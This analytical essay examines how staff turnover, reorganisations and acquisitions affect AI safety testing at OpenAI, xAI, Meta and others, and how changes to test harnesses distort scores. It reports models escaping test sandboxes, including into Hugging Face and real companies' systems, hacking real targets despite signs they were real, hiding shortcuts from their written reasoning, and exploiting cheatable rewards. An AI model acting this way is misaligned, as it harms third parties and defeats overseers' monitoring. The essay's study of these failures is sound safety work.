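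OpenAI also lost safety staff below the leadership level. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the work that people do, and that only about 16 remained by that August. This is one former employee's estimate, and Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit. People who leave one at a time are more likely to scatter what they know than a group that leaves together, which may take its way of working to the next employer. Each individual departure also looks small enough for a manager to ignore.

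The best direct evidence about institutional memory comes from another former employee, who wrote to Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised". If this was common, OpenAI's institutional memory was weak even before its largest reorganisation, and staff who didn't know what the company had promised could not escalate a broken promise.

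Brundage wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that recent additions to the board were steps in the right direction for safety culture. But Obsolete also quotes Brundage as writing that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. Engadget's corrected story, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), apologised for inaccurate information and described Scandinaro's move as the only change to the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

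The two sides disagree less than it seems, because both describe senior staff who are each responsible for one subject, such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI says these people report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, and still calls them a team. The arrangement isn't entirely new, since OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was spread across several teams.

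OpenAI no longer seems to have a person below Jain whose whole job is to look across the risk areas. That could matter because the risks interact. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get around monitoring and undermine the company's control of every other risk. A cybersecurity lead might rate such a model correctly while the biology lead kept relying on monitors it could evade. The Safety Advisory Group should catch this because it sees all the reports, but only after the tests are finished.

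### Putting safety under research

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the July merger would give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Chen also told Wired, in a remark that Gizmodo quoted, that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

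Having testers work beside the people training a model has some advantages. They can get the model's best performance more easily, and they hear about new abilities before these appear in a finished product. The Next Web also points out that a separate safety office can end up filing warnings without acting on them. Glaese was already head of alignment, so the safety staff did not go to a manager from outside the field.

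Critics answer that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a launch. The merger did not formally change the Safety Advisory Group's role or the chief executive's final say. But managers also influence promotions, budgets and computing time, and a tester who expects to be unpopular may run a less demanding test long before any report reaches the group. This pressure exists elsewhere too, including at Meta, where testers and builders ultimately report to the same executive. Outsiders would find it very difficult to detect, because there would be no record of a test that nobody proposed.

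Earlier events support the critics in one respect. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". If that was true, moving him may have done more damage than closing a team would have.

### Safety reports before and after the merger

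The clearest lapses in OpenAI's reporting came more than a year before the July merger. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a "frontier" model, though OpenAI also said the model improved significantly on GPT-4o in coding and following instructions. It had also released Deep Research, a web search tool, weeks before publishing the safety report, in which it called the product a frontier model. Also in April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days.

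OpenAI disputed that this made its testing less rigorous. Heidecke said automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. The new framework followed the same reasoning, with automated tests for every covered model and slower expert studies when the group asks for them. This should work well for dangers that testers already understand, but with a new danger, someone experienced first has to notice that the automated tests are missing it.

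Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the changes in OpenAI's updated safety framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the update but said it left out an earlier commitment to test models after fine-tuning, or extra training, to make them better in dangerous areas such as bioengineering. The new version mentions fine-tuning mainly as a consideration when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the files that would let anyone run and retrain it. OpenAI had also previously said it would not release a model above "medium risk". Under the new rules, it can lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must announce the change, show that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still protect the public better than the competitor does.

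These changes came within weeks of Candela's exit and of OpenAI's decision to bring all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. The timing is only slight evidence of a link between reorganisation and weaker reporting. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, which would put pressure on testing regardless of who was in charge. Candela had also worked closely on the new framework, so someone who knew the old one helped shape it.

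Soon after the merger, OpenAI published a good deal about Astra, its next major model, but posts about one model's safeguards can't replace comparable test results from several releases. A fair test of how the merger affected safety evaluation would compare reports from before and after July 2026 on which tests were included, how much time was allowed for them and what outside checks were done.

### How the framework slowed Astra

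Astra is the best case for judging whether OpenAI's procedure still worked. After several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cybersecurity ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated all its earlier models High or lower for cybersecurity risk.

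The framework delayed work on the model, and probably its release. OpenAI paused all activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of "plans to delay the release" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But OpenAI had given no firm release date, so outsiders cannot measure the delay.

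Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, as well as many Astra workloads that needed better security first.

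The wider slowdown was only partly due to the framework. OpenAI cited both the Astra finding and a breach during testing, in which other OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI deserves some credit for slowing down after an accident, but it deserves more for restricting Astra, because it did so in response to a test result.

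OpenAI did not follow the most literal reading of its framework, which says to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It let work on Astra continue where that work met the new controls. This is defensible if those controls are the Critical standard, but OpenAI was still putting them in place when it announced the finding. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and on August 18 it was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The people in charge that month therefore had to interpret the rule while applying it, which is when experience and independence matter most.

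On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level and described the stronger safeguards required for release. The finding slowed Astra's release but did not prevent it.

An unwelcome result became public within a day of the decision, although safety staff had been under research for only a few weeks and Scandinaro had reportedly left the preparedness post. This is evidence that the reorganisation had not already broken escalation. It is weaker evidence that the new structure is better, because the thresholds dated from before the merger and, as The Next Web noted, OpenAI had not said who made the decision. The people who built the tests may have left a procedure good enough to work without them, at least once. Any loss of institutional memory would more likely show up later, when OpenAI has to replace a test that no longer measures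 the danger.

### What the Hugging Face breach revealed

The breach reflects badly on how OpenAI ran its evaluations. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports at least three escapes from test environments in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered for the tests. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest.

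According to The Next Web, the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it. If so, it began before the July merger, and the merger cannot have caused it. Earlier departures might have contributed, but gaps in monitoring can also appear in a stable team whose models improve faster than expected. We don't yet have good reason to prefer either explanation.

OpenAI's response included a new escalation rule that may matter more than the change in reporting lines. When automated monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They do not have to wait for the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers,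 so managers will have an ongoing reason to reduce it.

This rule also suits a company with high staff turnover. Because the default is to stop, newcomers do not need to judge how worried to be or know the preferences of individual executives. However, the rule only covers dangerous behaviour during training and testing. A disappointing safeguard test before a launch still has to go through the longer procedure.

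### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI, having led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, Robinson criticised the culture of AI companies, writing that they were not being "nearly careful enough" and should be run more like nuclear plants.

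Robinson objected to OpenAI's basic method of releasing products, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

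Robinson's criticism is better evidence than most criticism from outside, because Robinson saw how a long series of reports was produced. It is still one person's judgement, and the quoted remarks criticise the pace and method of launches, not the July merger. If Robinson is right, moving the safety team back out of research would not fix much, since a separate team would face the same launch schedule.

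With Robinson's departure, OpenAI also loses knowledge of how its earlier reports were prepared. Someone who has led 12 reports knows which claims needed a second check, which team tends to send its results late and what the company decided to leave out last time. OpenAI continued to explain its safeguards in public with *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. It will take several more releases to judge whether its launch reports remain as good without Robinson.

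### Buying a testing tool that rivals use

In March 2026 OpenAI also announced the purchase of Promptfoo, a start-up that makes open-source evaluation software. The software lets developers compare models and attack their own AI applications to find weaknesses. It works with competitors' models as well as OpenAI's, so the purchase affects people outside OpenAI.

Independence is the most obvious concern, as it is when Scale tests Meta's models, although Meta owns only part of Scale. Promptfoo's engineers could unintentionally favour their new employer's models through their choice of default settings or of which attacks to update first.

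Open-source code gives users some protection because they can inspect how a test works, run it themselves, and keep using or changing released versions whatever OpenAI does next. But security tests quickly become outdated as models change and attackers find new methods. If OpenAI kept the best new attacks for its own products, the public version could remain open but become much less useful. Outsiders should therefore watch both the licence and how often the public code gets substantial updates, especially for rival models.

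A customer that builds on a model from one of OpenAI's rivals may not want OpenAI to see test results that show where its application fails. Running the software on its own machines largely avoids this problem, while using a service hosted by the vendor means trusting OpenAI to keep the results from its commercial teams. Some customers will switch to another tool, and their new scores may no longer be comparable with the old ones. The deal could be a clear gain for OpenAI's own evaluators, since they get specialists and working software at once.

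### A new owner at xAI

SpaceX's takeover of xAI was a larger change of ownership, because SpaceX acquired the developer itself. Under OpenAI's procedure, a disputed release can go as far as the company's own board. When another company owns the developer, the final decision can move to people who also run other businesses, such as SpaceX's rockets and satellites, even if the safety documents stay the same. The new owner could equally impose stricter engineering practices on a young AI company, so it isn't obvious in advance whether a takeover will weaken or strengthen safety evaluation.

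xAI was losing senior people in early 2026. Two of its co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other in February, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported alongside the resignations of safety-minded researchers elsewhere. The grouping is suggestive, but a co-founder may leave for money, exhaustion or a new project, and these two exits alone are no evidence that safety testing got worse. They would matter more if either founder had approved releases or was the person to whom testers took their concerns.

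A better measure would be to run the same tests on one Grok model from before the takeover and one from after, and to check whether each safety report was published with the model or weeks later. It would also help to know who accepts the remaining risk at launch, and whether that person now reports to SpaceX.

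## What happens to tests when the technical stack is rebuilt

Comparing a Grok model from before the takeover with one from after it is fair only if the test stays the same. The test often changes, because a buyer may move the acquired company onto its own systems, and newly hired engineers may replace software they didn't write. The tests then run on a different harness, which can change the scores even if the model hasn't changed.

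### How a harness changes a score

The harness sets a model's tools, time limits and scoring, as well as the instructions it gets and the number of answers it may submit. Researchers often call the part that lets a model act as an agent a "scaffold". Meta measured how some of these settings affected Muse Spark's results on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text called the flag.

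Meta let the model submit up to 100 flags per challenge, reasoning that people in hacking competitions also make wrong guesses. Allowing only one submission lowered the score by 5.6 percentage points on Cybench and by 7.8 on a larger set of challenges. Meta's reviewers also marked a few solutions as wrong because the model had taken them from published write-ups. A new harness without that check would have given a higher score.

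Limits on computing can even reverse the ranking of two models. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) compares the updated model with the original at different limits on output tokens, the units of text a model writes. At the lowest limit, the original solved 42.5% of the Cybench cybersecurity tasks and the update solved 35.4%. With ample tokens, the original solved 65.4% and the update solved 92.9%. The newer model reasons for longer before it reaches its first solutions, so a limit carried over from an older test harness could make a more dangerous model look safer.

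### How large the effect is

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro on a standard harness from SEAL, Scale's evaluation lab, and 55.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects this and other examples, including a single model whose score varied by up to nearly 48 points on a smaller programming test. By comparison, papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful progress.

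Some of these swings may be partly due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 customer-service tasks, changing only the setting that selected one of four agent designs. GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.400 to 0.667, a difference of four tasks. But random variation in a single trial was about 0.133, or two tasks, so the paper presents the result as an estimate, not a formal test. One design was the worst for all three models, which suggests that at least part of the effect is real.

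A change of harness does less harm if it raises or lowers every model's score equally, because the models' ranking stays the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that how closely rankings from different harnesses agreed depended heavily on the test. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second figure is very uncertain (range 0.004 to 0.577). The harness could also change which tasks a model solved without raising its total score. This is a particular worry for safety testing, because a steady average could hide that a model now fails the one task that would have revealed a dangerous skill.

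*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of harness, which is the best reason not to exaggerate the problem. Across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451, while the gap between the best and worst harnesses was 0.087, or 8.7 points. But the models compared varied widely in strength, and a developer usually compares a new model with its immediate predecessor. If those two differ by only a few points, a harness effect of 8.7 points is enough to hide the difference or create a false one.

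*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing a model in several harnesses when the aim is to measure the model itself. For dangerous abilities, the highest score probably matters more than the average, because an attacker with direct access to the model can build a harness too.

### Separating the harness from the model

Suppose a developer tests its models on 100 tasks. The old model solves 40 of them on the old harness. The developer then rebuilds its software and trains a new model, which solves 60 on the new harness, an apparent gain of 20 points. But the old model solves 52 on the new harness, so 12 points of the gain come from the harness and 8 from the model.

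Even this split is uncertain, because the 100 tasks are only a sample of those the developer could have used. The standard error of each score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. This comes to about 5 points for each score, and about 7 points for the difference between two scores if they are independent. The 95% range is roughly two standard errors either way, which gives 12 ± 14 points for the harness and 8 ± 14 for the model. The total gain of 20 is too large to put down to chance, but either part alone could be zero.

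Testers can narrow the range because both models attempt the same tasks. If the new model solves 14 tasks that the old one missed, and misses 6 that the old one solved, the standard error of the difference falls to 4.4 points and the range narrows to 8 ± 9, which still just includes zero. With 400 tasks and the same proportions, the range would be about 8 ± 4, and the developer could be fairly confident that the new model is better.

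The calculation so far uses three scores. The fourth, the new model on the old harness, shows whether the harness helps both models equally. If the new model solves 48 tasks there, the harness adds 12 points to each model and the split holds. Suppose instead that it solves only 43:

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| New model | 43 | 60 | 17 |
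| Gain from model | 3 | 8 | |

The new model is now 8 points better on one harness and 3 points better on the other. The difference between those gains,

(60 − 52) − (43 − 40) = 5

is called the interaction, and here it means that the new harness suits the new model better. No single figure for "the model's share" is then correct, so the developer should publish all four scores. It should also be careful about reading much into the interaction, which combines the errors of four scores and has a standard error of about 10 points if they are independent.

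*MedicalHarness* (2026) extends this method to many models, harnesses and repeated runs by splitting each score into five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The "harness share" is the proportion of total variation that comes from the harness effect and the interaction combined. It is 88% for the four scores in the table. A reader who saw only the rise from 40 to 60 would probably have credited most of it to the new model.

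Comparing scores from the old and new harnesses takes only simple arithmetic, but the developer needs working copies of both the old model and the old harness. Anthropic had both when it updated the software for its virology test, so it could tell that the ranking of two models had reversed. A company that shuts down its old system on the day it switches over can never collect the missing scores from the old harness. The simplest precaution is to keep the old harness running until testers have run both models on both versions.

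### Meta's rebuild and the Muse Spark comparisons

Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying it had rebuilt its technical stack "from the ground up" in nine months, faster than in any of its earlier development cycles. The work included model architecture, optimisation and data curation, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. These are changes to how Meta trains models, and outsiders can't tell from them how much of its testing software Meta replaced.

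The Muse Spark report gives scores for Muse Spark and the older Llama 4 Maverick on the same test harness, but outsiders can't compare the Maverick scores with results from whatever tests Meta used in 2025.

Meta's notes on its comparisons with other developers are more informative. On Cybench, Muse Spark solved 65.4% of all 40 challenges. Meta compared this with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 93.0%, which it took from Anthropic and which covered only 37 challenges. The missing three cannot explain the gap, because Claude would have scored 86.0% even if it had failed all of them, still more than 20 points above Muse Spark.

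The mismatch is harder to correct for on CyScenarioBench, a private test of long, multi-stage attacks. Its creator, the security firm Irregular, ran Muse Spark on 10 scenarios. OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.4 came from an earlier version with 11. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 11.0% of attempts on average and solved five scenarios at least once. If the only change was the removal of one scenario, GPT-5.4's average on the other ten could be anywhere from 2.1% to 12.1%, depending on how often it had solved the one removed. If Irregular also revised the remaining scenarios, even those limits don't hold. (Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the description of the test, carries a warning that it is a working draft.)

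The uncertainty made little difference in April because Muse Spark completed none of the scenarios, and Meta got much the same results when it ran Irregular's challenges on its own harness. But if a model had scored 8%, its developer could not have known whether the model was ahead of or behind GPT-5.4.

Meta also ran a competitor's model on its harness for CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.2% on Meta's harness, compared with the 66.6% that Anthropic had published. Meta suggests that the harness and random variation may both have contributed to the difference. Muse Spark scored 43.5%, which was 28.7 points below Claude's score on the shared harness and 23.1 points below the published figure. Meta used the published figure in its summary table, which made Muse Spark look slightly closer to Claude than it was in Meta's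 own test. Still, checking a harness against a rival's model is good practice, and a developer can do it even after losing its old system.

Meta's July report shows why the old model should be tested again whenever the test may have changed. In April, Muse Spark scored 46.2 on BioDesign Tools, a set of computational biology tasks. In July, Meta reported 39.2 for the same model and 55.2 for the updated one. The updated model's gain is 9 points over the April score but 16 over the July one. The score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose instead, from 59.5 to 62.4, which could be the kind of interaction described above or noise.

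The change was larger on StrongREJECT v2, which measures how often attacks get past a model's safeguards. The original Muse Spark's rate fell from 44.6% to 25.2% between the two reports, and Gemini's fell from 81.7% to 51.0%. Because both fell so far, Meta most likely changed the attacks or the scoring, though Google may also have updated Gemini. The new Muse Spark scored 0.5%, a big improvement on either of the original's scores, but the fair comparison is with the later one, 25.2%.

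Meta also ran Cybench on the original model as released but on a helpful-only version of the update, which scored 92.9%. Some of the 27.5-point rise could therefore reflect fewer refusals. The effect may be small, because Meta had checked for refusals in April, but testing both models in the same form would have removed the doubt.

### Test failures without a merger

Developers also make serious mistakes in testing and training without a merger, so a merger does not necessarily cause the failures that follow it. Google and Anthropic had the same kind of accident with their models' written reasoning, though neither had recently merged.

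*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts. The penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning, which Google says was an accident. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A tester who relied on the written reasoning would have seen an improvement while the model was hiding more. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

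Anthropic found that it, too, had accidentally trained on written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the fault to several misconfigurations in the software for the company's training environments, which are simulated tasks on which models practise. It says that other problems came from "messy code accumulating over time". Anthropic was also creating environments faster than it could check them. The paper doesn't mention staff turnover as a cause.

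In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to the training environments for about a month and overhauled the software to fix faults in them. It wrote a specification for every environment to meet, asked the people responsible for each one to test and repair it, and required every repaired environment to pass a new check before going back into training. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Some faults still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Replacing an old system can therefore be safer than leaving it alone, at least if the company stops long enough to check the replacement.

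### Security tests that reached real companies

Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. Anthropic had instructed the models that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company had noticed.

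In one exercise, Irregular gave the fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. When Claude couldn't reach the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one because the site was not widely known. Because new sites appear all the time, Irregular now wants to repeat the check before every run.

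The fault lasted for months. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching 141,006 test runs, the earliest incident dating from April. In September it reported that this search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It had then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The earlier runs involved different models from the later ones, so the faulty set-up had outlasted at least one change of model without anyone checking whether the tests were sealed off.

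Nobody noticed the incidents, partly because Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation with thousands of simulations. The incidents were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary security monitors were little help because they flag almost everything a model does in a hacking test.

Other developers had similar problems. Meta told one of its models to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website had the same name. Meta said that Irregular had wrongly allowed internet access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, The Indian Express, September). When several developers use the same specialist tester,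 they can compare their results more easily, but the tester's mistakes affect all of them.

Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It later concluded that its models' behaviour was also at fault, since they had ignored evidence that the targets were real. Irregular blames the choice of name on a human oversight. Neither company blames staff changes or a rebuild, but the misunderstanding resembles what can happen when a team changes employer. One organisation built the test, another wrote the instructions, and each held an assumption that the other could have corrected. Irregular now plans to document the set-up and assumptions of every challenge with its customers.

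The repairs also change the tests. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Irregular argues that some scenarios need controlled access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Anthropic now tells evaluators to state which targets are off limits and to stop any run that goes beyond them. These precautions are sensible, but a model may well score differently under them, and comparing its score with one from early 2026 would repeat the error in the 100-task example. Testers should therefore rerun at least one older model under the new rules.

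### What hospitals found when they replaced their record systems

Hospitals have much more experience than AI developers in replacing software that safety depends on. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016), in *Adverse Inpatient Outcomes During the Transition to a New Electronic Health Record System*, studied 17 US hospitals that switched record systems, with 399 nearby hospitals as controls. They used difference-in-differences to compare patients admitted in the 90 days before and after each switch, and found no overall rise in deaths or readmissions.

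*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes how a new record system at a medical centre in Spokane, Washington, failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for care, such as scans and specialist appointments. When the system couldn't match an order to a destination, it sent the order to a queue that staff didn't know about. Reviewers identified 149 cases of harm.

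Both findings can be true. An average over 17 hospitals can hide serious trouble at one of them. If the hospitals were the same size and the death rate at one rose by a percentage point, the average would rise by only 0.06 points. The two investigations also covered different kinds of harm. Barnett and colleagues counted deaths and readmissions among hospitalized patients, whereas a lost order for an outpatient scan may delay a diagnosis for months without causing either. The Spokane centre was also not one of the 17 hospitals, because it switched in 2020, four years after Barnett and colleagues published.

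The inspector general's method was better for finding a specific fault because reviewers tracked where individual orders went. But without a control group, they could not tell whether patients were worse off overall than under the old system, which may also have lost orders. Barnett and colleagues could address that question, but only for the outcomes they measured.

A developer that replaces its testing software needs to check both the test scores and where warnings are sent. Running old and new models on both the old and new software would reveal a shift in average scores, but not that warnings now go to the inbox of someone who has left. To check for that, testers could plant an alarming result in the new system and see whether it reaches a person who can stop the release.

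## Studies of people and teams who change employer

When someone leaves, a warning can end up in the wrong inbox, and the person may also leave behind some of what made them good at the job. There are no good measurements yet of how well AI safety testers perform before and after a move. The closest evidence comes from studies of heart surgeons and financial analysts, who are also highly trained and sought after, and whose results researchers can count.

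### Surgeons who operate at several hospitals

Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, studied heart bypass surgery in Pennsylvania, where many surgeons work at more than one hospital. The surgeon is usually a contractor, while the hospital employs the nurses and technicians, so the same surgeon works with different teams and equipment in the same few months. This avoids a common problem in studies of job moves, where people also gain experience between one job and the next.

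The data cover more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals. Huckman and Pisano estimated how a patient's risk of dying in hospital depended on how many bypasses the surgeon had done at that same hospital in the previous quarter, and how many at other hospitals. They adjusted for how ill each patient was and for the recent records of both surgeon and hospital.

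Practice helped surgeons mostly at the hospital where they had gained it. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between surgeons) in operations at the same hospital was associated with a risk of death 0.34 percentage points lower, a fall of about 19% from the average predicted risk of 1.8%. A similar increase in operations at other hospitals was associated with a fall of 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

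Individual skill still mattered a great deal. Surgeons with a poor record across all their hospitals went on to have worse results at any one of them, whereas the hospital's own record had no detectable effect. Dividing their time between hospitals worsened most surgeons' results only modestly. Huckman and Pisano calculated that a surgeon with a 3.00% patient death rate who split operations 60/40 between two hospitals could lower the rate to about 2.68% by working only at the main one.

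The reason local practice helps is less clear. A busy surgeon gets to know the hospital's staff and equipment, but also brings in a lot of money and so may be able to demand the best nurses. Huckman and Pisano used the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a rough measure of this influence. A larger share seemed to help, but the evidence was weak, and including the share in the analysis also weakened the evidence that local practice matters more than practice elsewhere. The version of their paper published in 2006, which Healthcare Economist (2009) quotes, favours familiarity with the hospital's assets as the explanation but calls the evidence preliminary.

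A safety tester needs both familiarity and influence. Knowing which engineer can fix a broken tool helps little if that engineer has no time for a newcomer. A tester may also adapt more slowly than a surgeon, because a surgeon soon learns whether a patient has died, while a tester might not find out for months that they missed an ability in a model.

### Star analysts who changed banks

Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria followed people who left one employer completely. Their article, *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), covers 1,052 stock analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted analysts as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the best in an industry, based on a poll of the money managers who use their research.

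In the year after changing banks, 46% of the stars did poorly. Their performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour. Some new colleagues resented the stars' pay and withheld information from them.

The drop in performance was largest for analysts who went from one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one. Analysts who moved between similar banks did worse for two years, then did as well as those who had stayed. Those who moved from a small bank to a big one often had no drop. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) reported in *Can They Take It With Them* that analysts who brought colleagues along also showed no significant decline, either at first or later.

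That last result is encouraging for team moves, but it has other possible explanations. A bank that hires a whole team has probably committed more money to making the move work. Analysts who can persuade colleagues to follow them may also be better at winning support at a new company. And some decline is likely whenever people move at the peak of their careers, with or without colleagues.

The rankings also reflect more than skill. Money managers judged accessibility and service as well as earnings forecasts, so an analyst could fall in the rankings because the new bank had a weaker sales team. Nobody ranks safety testers this way, but they also depend on other people, such as engineers who can supply a helpful-only version of the model.

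Keeping a team together does not guarantee that it will succeed at a new employer. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in February 1990, its head of equities, Arthur Kirsch, took 70 professionals to County NatWest Securities. Most of the stars left within two years because they could not rebuild their business there, and Kirsch resigned in December 1992. The Virtue AI hires left Meta after about three months.

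### Staff who arrive with an acquisition

Kirsch's colleagues chose to move, but in most acquisitions the founders and investors agree to the sale and the rest of the staff find out afterwards. Kim (2020) argues in *Organizational Mismatch* that acquired staff leave so quickly because they did not choose their new employer.

Kim used US Census records of 3,700 purchases of high-tech start-ups between 1990 and 2011 to compare about 230,000 acquired workers with 1.6 million regular hires by the same buyers in the same year. Kim matched the two groups on earnings, age and gender, and excluded founders and the earliest employees because they may have had a say in the sale.

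In the first year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. (*Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, by Somers, reports that an earlier version of the work put the first figure at 33%.) The gap narrowed over the next two years, which suggests that people who were a poor fit found out early. If anything, the figures understate the early losses, because Kim excluded the roughly one-tenth of acquired staff who never properly started work for the buyer.

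Kim tested the explanation by estimating how much like a start-up each company was from how many of its former employees later joined other start-ups. When the old employer was more like a start-up than the buyer, acquired staff were about 50% more likely to leave in the first year than other acquired staff. The same mismatch made no difference for ordinary hires, who had presumably accepted it when they took the job. This fits Kim's explanation well, but the records don't distinguish people who quit from people the buyer dismissed. Kim found no major difference in how often the two groups became unemployed after leaving, which makes mass dismissals less likely but doesn't rule them out.

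High earners were more likely to leave than their colleagues, probably because they had better offers elsewhere. A buyer that wants a safety team's knowledge could therefore, within months, lose the people who hold most of it. Companies that had bought several start-ups got better at keeping staff.

The later version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), found a smaller gap when the founders stayed, when the workers had been at the start-up longer and when the buyer ran it as a separate unit. A separate unit may keep its people and habits, but its safety testers are further from the executives who decide on releases. The buyer would need to give the team a direct route to those executives.

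### How often AI staff move

Moves between AI developers can be much faster than the ones in these older studies. Luke Metz left OpenAI to help start Thinking Machines Lab, rejoined OpenAI in January 2026 and went to Meta that August, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's former head of safety systems, was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Weng was said to be returning to OpenAI. Google spent about $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, who still left in less than two years, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) ("Two legends lost in three days").

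Well-known people aren't typical employees, but broader figures also show high turnover. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired in the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta (Fortune, 2025).

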